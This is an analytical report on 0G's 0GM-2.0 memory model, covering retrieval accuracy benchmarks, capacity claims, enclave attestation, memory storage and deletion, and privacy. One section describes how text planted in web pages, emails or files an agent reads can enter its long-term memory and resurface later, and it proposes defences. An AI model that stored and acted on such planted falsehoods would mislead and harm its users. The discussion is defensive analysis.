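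In *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested RAG methods on counting, sorting and finding extremes in a collection of more than 2,000 résumés. Each search returned 20 documents, but 42.6% of the questions depended on more than that. The existing methods scored about 1.5 out of 100 at best, although one of them reached 41 on HotpotQA. Missing documents can't fully explain the low scores, because 18% of the questions needed five documents or fewer. The models were also small, and Luo and colleagues didn't test any with the full collection in its context window. Their own system, which filters whole documents and has separate tools for counting and sorting, scored only 6.6.

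Lee and colleagues also included counting questions, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the other likely base of 0GM-2.0, writing the answers. MemAgent, which reads the whole history in pieces and notes what is relevant to the question, did best on the two sets of long documents. It answered 36.5% of the counting questions about Wikipedia revisions and 51.6% of those about code changes, against 15.9% and 38.9% for RAG. Full-context reading scored 22.2% and 21.1%, partly because Lee and colleagues capped the input at 65,000 tokens and many histories were longer. On very short lists of simple facts, RAG did much better than MemAgent, by 80% to 24.3%.

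A model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations to read a full memory from beginning to end, not counting attention. At 125 trillion operations a second, that would take one GPU about an hour and a half, which is too long for a chat but could be acceptable for an occasional report. If the relevant messages all contain the word "landlord", an ordinary program can find them in half a gigabyte of text within seconds, and the model then only has to check which ones are complaints.

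**The latest value** needs only one passage, but many older passages also match the question. If 20 messages about Tom's moves match equally well and the search picks 16 at random, it includes the newest 80% of the time. With 100 such messages, the chance is 16%. A search that can sort by date avoids the problem.

Old values also cause errors even when the newest value is present. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models the current fact together with other memories. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when the other memories were unrelated. When an obsolete version of the fact replaced one of them, it answered only 33 correctly, and every wrong answer gave the obsolete value, even though the prompt made the order of events clear. Qwen3 made only nine mistakes.

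Having the whole record in the window doesn't solve this, because the record includes all the old values. According to *Unable to Forget* (2025), accuracy falls as updates accumulate, and the wrong answers come from earlier and earlier values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, old information disrupted recall of new information more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

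RAG can even do better here, because it leaves out much of the old text. On questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, Bao and colleagues report 91.0% for GPT-4.1-mini with RAG and 76.9% with the full history. In Lee and colleagues' tests, RAG led by 36.7% to 23.3% on the latest values in Wikipedia revisions and was practically level on computer code. Retrieving selected text therefore suits this task reasonably well, provided the messages are dated and the search returns the newest one.

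These comparisons all use histories far shorter than 120 million tokens. MEME's fit in GPT-4o-mini's 128,000-token window, which is about a thousandth as large. If an account were full, answering a question that needs all the text would require the system to scan it in pieces or use records prepared in advance. A bigger memory can make a selective model less accurate at counting, because the same 16 documents then cover a smaller share of the complaints.

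### Does external search make the capacity unremarkable?

RAG over an external database has no fixed limit on how much text it can hold. At the earlier estimate of 8 KB per 500-token passage, a billion tokens would need about 20 GB for the vectors and the text, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their MSA paper that external storage "scales naturally to lifetime-sized memory banks". By capacity alone, 120 million tokens is unremarkable. 0G also gave the rival models a retrieval system in its benchmark tests, so they could draw on text outside their context windows.

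The best argument for 0GM-2.0's memory is about retrieval, which is harder than storage. Chen and colleagues argue that a separate search system matches text only superficially, and that a router trained together with the model can find passages such a system misses. If they are right, 120 million tokens in 0GM-2.0 could be more useful than the same number in a database.

Lee and colleagues' results provide some support for the idea that the gains come from search. When they replaced Qwen3.6 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the answering model, full-context scores rose by 55.7%, but scores with retrieval or memory systems rose by only 1.7% on average. The first figure is inflated because Gemini could also read up to 1 million tokens instead of 65,000. Still, a stronger answering model evidently can't do much with the wrong passages. EverMind's lead over RAG with the same Qwen model supports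 the router more directly, although repeated searches and fine-tuning may explain much of that lead.

The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. Gollapudi and colleagues found that MSA's router was no better than a much smaller embedding model at finding the right passage. Bao and colleagues' plain RAG system, which uses ordinary search, came first among the memory systems in six of seven comparisons, ahead of programs that extract facts, write summaries or maintain graphs. Its reranker alone added 3.9 points. However, none of the other systems had a trained router inside the language model, so this result raises the standard 0GM-2.0 has to meet but doesn't test its method.

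Bao and colleagues report one finding that favours 0G's design. When they replaced the original messages with extracted facts, the score on one benchmark fell from 48.3% to 28.7%. 0G says its model quotes the original messages, so it should avoid that loss, but so should any RAG system that stores the original text.

A direct test would measure how often the selected passages include everything needed to answer a question. 0G could compare its own router with a well-tuned external search, allowing both the same number of searches and the same amount of text. It could repeat the test with 1 million, 10 million and 120 million tokens in memory. If the router's lead grew with the size of the memory, that would be an argument for building the memory into the model. No such results for 0GM-2.0 have turned up.

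### The "largest memory model"

If "largest" in 0G's announcement refers to memory capacity rather than parameter count, the obvious comparison is with EverMind's MSA. 0GM-2.0's 120 million tokens is only 1.2 times MSA's 100 million.

EverMind's figure was also the size it tested, not a limit of the method. At 120 million tokens, the routing keys would take 69 GB. With two copies of the model, the total is 85 GB, which fits easily on the two 80 GB GPUs that EverMind used. The same GPUs could hold the routing keys for about 250 million tokens if they needed no room for computation. An extra 20 million tokens therefore depends on hardware and on what 0G chooses to offer each customer, and doesn't require a better architecture.

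Magic's LTM-2-mini also had a capacity of 100 million tokens. In the passage that Willison quotes, Magic describes those tokens as a context window, which would be about 380 times the size of 0GM-2.0's. But customers can't use LTM-2-mini, so 0GM-2.0 may well have the "largest" built-in memory they can buy today, not counting external databases.

Nothing supports the word for the other two quantities. 0G hasn't published how many tokens 0GM-2.0 attends to for one answer. On correct use, EverMind has published a score for MSA with 100 million tokens in memory, while the benchmarks that Riley names probably used collections of 10 million tokens or fewer. MSA is still ahead on the largest memory with a published test score.

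## Privacy, deletion and false memories

Customers reach 0GM-2.0 through 0G Private Computer, which 0G Labs opened in April 2026. The service offers models from many developers through a website and a programming interface that works like OpenAI's. By August it had 28 models and 15,000 users, who had sent 17 million requests, according to Pulse 2.0's *0G Private Computer Passes 250 Billion Tokens*. New users can sign in with an email address and pay in dollars or in 0G's digital currency. 0G accepts card deposits of $5 to $3,000 each, with identity checks that depend on the card's country. When it introduced card deposits, it warned that some regions might not have access at first.

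0G does not appear to have published a price for 0GM-2.0. In August, it listed 0GM-1.0 at 0.29 and 1.77 units of its currency per million tokens, presumably for input and output. The new model may cost more because its memory has to be stored. The cost of a question also depends on whether 0G charges for old text that the model rereads. If it does, a customer whose 50-token question retrieves ten 1,000-token documents could pay for 10,050 input tokens. 0G does not appear to have published any usage limits beyond those in its catalogue on memory, context window and output.

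### What attestation proves

0G bases its privacy claims on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and can attest to the code it runs. On 0G's service, an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 or H200 chip together form the isolated area, called an enclave. In outline, attestation works like this:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in it.
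2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software they expect.
4. The customer sends an encrypted prompt into the enclave, and the enclave signs its answer.

Before sending any data, the customer can confirm that a genuine enclave is running "the exact code you expect" (Cohere, *Remote Attestation*). 0G can also check the signature on an individual answer if the customer adds a setting to the request (0G, *Verifiable Execution*).

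How much of this a customer gets depends on the trust mode. 0G's *Data Privacy & Zero Data Retention* describes three.

| Trust mode | Where the model runs | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Private | in an enclave | the software that produced the answer |
| Verified | in an enclave or at an outside company | the software, or only the route to the company |
| Standard | at any provider | nothing |

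In verified mode, the outside company can read the prompt and handles it under its own terms. For example, when 0G (2026) added DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, Alibaba ran the model and 0G attested only the connection to Alibaba. A request that doesn't specify a mode can go to any provider.

By August, only 5 of the service's 28 models kept prompts in an enclave while the model worked on them, according to Pulse 2.0, although 0G (2026) wrote at the April launch that every request ran inside one. Another 15 models had an attested route, and 8 had neither. 0G (2026) mentions in a September post about another model that 0GM-1.0 was in a sealed enclave. 0GM-2.0 may be in one too, but nothing found so far confirms this. A customer could check by sending 0GM-2.0 a request in private mode, which fails if the model isn't available in an enclave.

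Even a program that passes full attestation could save every message to disk. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to dstack, the tool 0G recommends for checking its enclaves, warns that a verified build guarantees "build integrity, not code quality". To rule out such storage, someone would have to read the code and match it to the fingerprint, but no public code for 0GM-2.0 has been found.

The hardware has limits as well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses recent attacks by people with physical access to the machines. Its author works at Ritual, a company that uses the same kind of technology. He also objects that customers using an enclave in a large company's cloud often have to trust that company's verification service instead of checking the hardware directly.

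### Where the memory could be

0G promises "zero data retention". Its Router, which passes each request to a provider, handles prompts and answers only while the request runs and never writes them to storage. (This is not the router that searches a memory bank.) 0G says it keeps only billing data, such as the wallet address, model, number of tokens and time, and that there is "no conversation table". But 0GM-2.0 is supposed to quote messages from earlier sessions, and Heinrich told Riley that he expects agents to work on tasks for weeks and months, so someone must store the messages between requests. 0G's privacy documentation doesn't mention 0GM-2.0 or a lasting memory.

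The two promises are compatible if the customer stores the memory, which is practical when the memory is small. A million tokens are about 4 MB of text, and a GPU could encode them in under a minute, by the earlier estimate for a model with 3 billion active parameters. This is less practical for a full account, which would take one GPU about an hour and a half to encode. Uploading a finished 207 GB memory bank instead would take 28 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. A limit "per account" also suggests that 0G or a provider stores the memory.

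If the provider that runs the model stores the memory, the promise could still be literally true of the Router, though most customers would understand it more broadly. Storing it there would also complicate the service, because 0G spreads requests across several providers and switches to another when one fails. The new provider would need a copy of the customer's memory, or the model would lose access to it.

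A third possibility is encrypted storage outside the provider. *0g memory*, a separate tool that saves coding agents' sessions, encrypts them with a key that only the user holds and stores them on 0G's storage network. Nothing connects the tool to 0GM-2.0, but it shows that 0G's developers have a suitable design. The enclave would fetch the encrypted memory, get the key from the customer and keep the memory decrypted only while working.

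Some storage on disk seems unavoidable in the second and third cases. The routing keys of one full account take up 69 GB, so keeping them in GPU memory would nearly fill an 80 GB GPU even when the customer was inactive. An enclave protects data during computation, but data on disk is only as safe as its encryption key. If 0G holds that key, 0G can read the memory. If only the enclave can get it, the customer relies on the attested code and on whatever system gives the key to a new enclave after a restart. If only the customer has it, nobody else can read the memory at rest, but losing the key means losing the memory.

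Key management is a known weak point. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found that secrets could leak under the tool's default key service, and recommended a further audit of that service because the first had missed parts of it. The audit wasn't about 0G, and dstack's developers may have fixed the flaw since. Such a flaw could do much more damage in a service that stores years of conversation than in one that keeps nothing, where it would expose only the requests being processed at the time.

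OpenAI has faced a related problem. It also offers some customers zero retention, but certain misuse becomes visible only across several requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system meant to connect requests for safety purposes without breaking that promise. A service may therefore be able to connect requests and still offer zero retention, but it has to explain how. No information has turned up on where 0GM-2.0's memory is stored, who holds the keys, how long the memory lasts, or what happens when an account is full or closed.

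### Deleting a memory

An operator can easily delete a whole document from an MSA bank, as long as they also remove the document's original text, any backups and the KV cache of any open conversation.

Deleting part of a document takes a little more work. Suppose the system stores each day of conversation as one document, and the user wants to remove one sentence. Every later token from that day could attend to the sentence, and each stored vector is an average over 64 tokens, so the system has to cut the sentence from the text and encode the day again. This would take a GPU about a second for 20,000 tokens.

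A fact is much harder to delete when later messages repeat it. If the user removes the message that says Tom works in Leeds, the bank may still contain the model's suggestion of a restaurant near Tom's office in Leeds, a question about trains to Leeds for Tom's birthday, and a summary of both. Each is a separate document. If there are five such documents and the system has a 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all five only 59% of the time. Deletion, like counting, fails if the system misses one message. A keyword search for "Leeds" would help, but it would miss a message that says only "the same city as my brother".

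If a user types "Forget that Tom works in Leeds" into the chat, the system may store that message as a new memory containing the fact. To prevent this, a delete function has to work outside the conversation or keep such requests out of the memory bank.

Whether the vectors themselves carry traces of a deleted message depends on how CMSA makes them. If 0G encodes each document separately, as EverMind does, the vectors for a message that doesn't mention Tom's job contain no trace of it. But if 0G saves the vectors that the model computed during the conversation, the model could have attended to the deleted message when it computed the vectors for every later one. Those vectors could then keep traces of Tom's job even where their text doesn't mention it. The only safe remedy would be to encode the rest of that conversation again. Removing a fact from a fixed-size memory would be harder still,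 because the fact never had its own entry.

The system could make deletion more thorough by recording which documents the model used for each answer. If an answer used document 45, deleting that document would also flag the answer and any later answers based on it. The record would add only a few numbers per answer. It would not catch messages in which the user repeated the deleted information unprompted.

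A cruder way for the operator to delete an encrypted memory is to destroy its only key. Nobody can then read the memory, even if copies remain on a storage network that never erases anything. This suits a customer who is closing an account, but it doesn't help with a single message unless each message has its own key.

### How a false statement can last

A memory can also contain things that were never true. The user may have made a mistake or a joke, or described an imaginary case. The model may have made something up in an earlier answer, and the system stored it with the rest of the conversation. An agent may have read a web page, email or code file in which somebody had planted a false statement for it to find.

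A false statement usually loses its influence when the conversation ends, but a model with a memory can store it unused for months until a question resembles it. By then, the page it came from may be gone, and the user may not remember the conversation. The formula MSA's router uses to score passages has no term for whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

The risk grows with the length of the record. Suppose an agent reads 100 outside documents a day, and one in 10,000 contains a harmful falsehood. On any given day, the chance of having read at least one is about 1%. After a year, the chance that at least one is in the memory is 97%. (Both rates are assumptions, and a stored statement does no harm until the model retrieves and believes it.)

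An error can also multiply. Suppose the model once wrote, wrongly, that Tom lives in Hull. When the user asks for help with a visit, the model finds that answer and plans a journey to Hull, and the system stores the plan. After three such requests, four documents contain the error. If the user then corrects it, the system holds one correct document and four wrong ones, and all five match the next question about Tom.

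In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, models sometimes repeated an obsolete fact even though the current one was also present. These facts had once been true, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to planted falsehoods. But the model's task is much the same, since it has to choose between two statements that both fit the question. A planted statement may be more dangerous in one respect, because the memory may contain nothing that contradicts it.

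Attestation doesn't protect against any of this. An enclave that faithfully computes an answer from a false memory will sign it like any other.

MSA's structure does allow some defences. The system could label each document with its source, such as "user", "model" or "web page". The label would barely affect the compressed vectors, since five tokens are only 8% of a 64-token average and appear only in the document's first chunk. But the full label would be in the model's input when the system reloads the original text. A stronger defence is to keep outside material in a separate bank and search only the user's own messages for questions about the user. This would have stopped a web page from changing the answer about where Tom lives, but it would not have prevented the model's own error about Hull if the model's answers were in the same bank as the user's messages.

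If the operator learns that harmful content entered the memory on a certain day, it can remove every document added since, provided the system recorded the dates. This restores the earlier memory exactly, but the customer loses everything else added in that period. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, the agent could ask the user to confirm any remembered detail it depends on. Frequent questions would make the memory less useful, so this makes sense only where a mistake would be serious.

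There is no known test of 0GM-2.0 with false or planted memories. EverMind's benchmarks don't measure this risk either, because the judge scores each answer against a reference answer that the documents are supposed to support.

### Limiting what the assistant reveals

True memories can do harm too if they come up at the wrong moment. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation. The assistant needs to know what food the user likes, but a memory search may also return the user's exact home address. Deleting the address isn't a good solution, because the assistant will need it to fill in a form.

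Sanitized Privacy-Mapped Memory (SP-Mem) keeps exact private values in a protected store, separate from the memory that the assistant normally searches. When a message arrives, the system extracts facts and relations from it and marks private values of 37 types. In the searchable memory, it replaces each value with a substitute name, a partly masked version, a range of numbers or a more general description. If a request needs an exact value, the system asks the user for permission and fetches only that value. If the user refuses, the assistant answers from the altered text.

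Wang and colleagues tested SP-Mem with 100 invented users, each with 21 earlier conversations and 54 new requests. The requests concerned finance, medicine, education, mental support and general tasks. Some needed only preferences, while others needed private values that the user either allowed or refused to share. When a request needed only preferences, a model with the whole history in its context window revealed an exact private value in 16% of its answers, compared with 0.33% when it used SP-Mem. At 20 such requests a day, the model would reveal a private value in about 1,170 answers a year with the whole history and 24 with SP-Mem. This does little harm if only the user reads the answers, but an agent may send them to a restaurant or an employer.

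An LLM judge compared SP-Mem's answers with those of the full-history model and three other memory systems. The table shows the share of comparisons that SP-Mem won or tied on how well the answer completed the task, as a range across four answering models.

| Compared with | Private values allowed or not needed | Private values refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 45–71% | 87–96% |
| MemOS | 77–94% | 88–95% |
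| Mem0 | 81–95% | 91–96% |
| Zep | 79–96% | 89–96% |

These figures make SP-Mem look better because they count ties in its favour. Two identical systems would score 100%. SP-Mem's 45% with one of the four models means it did worse than the full history in more than half of those comparisons. Still, it used only 26% to 31% as many tokens as the full history, though slightly more than the other memory systems.

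The system recognised 99.2% of private values when it wrote them to memory. That is impressive for a short history, but misses add up in a long one. At that rate, 1,000 mentions of private values would leave about eight in the searchable memory. The system also failed to ask for permission in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have, depending on the model. The exposure measure counts only exact values, so it would miss an answer that revealed an address by naming the café downstairs.

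0G says 0GM-2.0 is designed to quote the original messages, which conflicts with SP-Mem's approach. MSA could still accommodate something like SP-Mem. It already separates the compressed vectors from the original text, and the system could ask for permission before reloading a private passage. The system would have to compute the vectors from the altered text, because vectors computed from the original could still carry the private value.

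0G advertises that a team can share one funded wallet and give each agent its own access key, while the memory limit applies to the whole account. If all the keys also share one memory, an agent working for one colleague could quote another colleague's private conversation. It isn't known whether 0GM-2.0 keeps a separate memory for each key.

### Checking what the model recalled

A memory bank is hard to inspect because nobody can read its averaged keys and values as text. A leaked bank could still expose what it stores, since anyone who also had a copy of the model could question the model about it. EverMind's model could still answer some questions without the original text, although some of those answers may have come from its training.

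MSA makes inspection easier in Memory Interleave, where the model generates the numbers of the documents to retrieve. The operator can save those numbers with the answer. If the model wrongly sends someone to Hull, the operator could use them to find the document with the mistake.

The record is incomplete, however, because the router also gives the model compressed vectors from many documents that the record doesn't list. A listed document also may not have affected the answer. To test whether it did, the operator could temporarily remove the document and ask the same question again.

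CMSA may keep a similar record. Its promised word-for-word quotations suggest that the system reloads original messages. But it isn't known whether the model names the messages it uses, whether the system saves that information or whether customers can see it.

Customers can't rely on the Router for a record either, and 0G's *Router FAQ* advises anyone who needs a log of prompts and answers to keep their own. A customer with a complete log can check any quotation 0GM-2.0 gives by using an ordinary text search. The search would catch an invented quotation, but not a real one that a later message had made obsolete.
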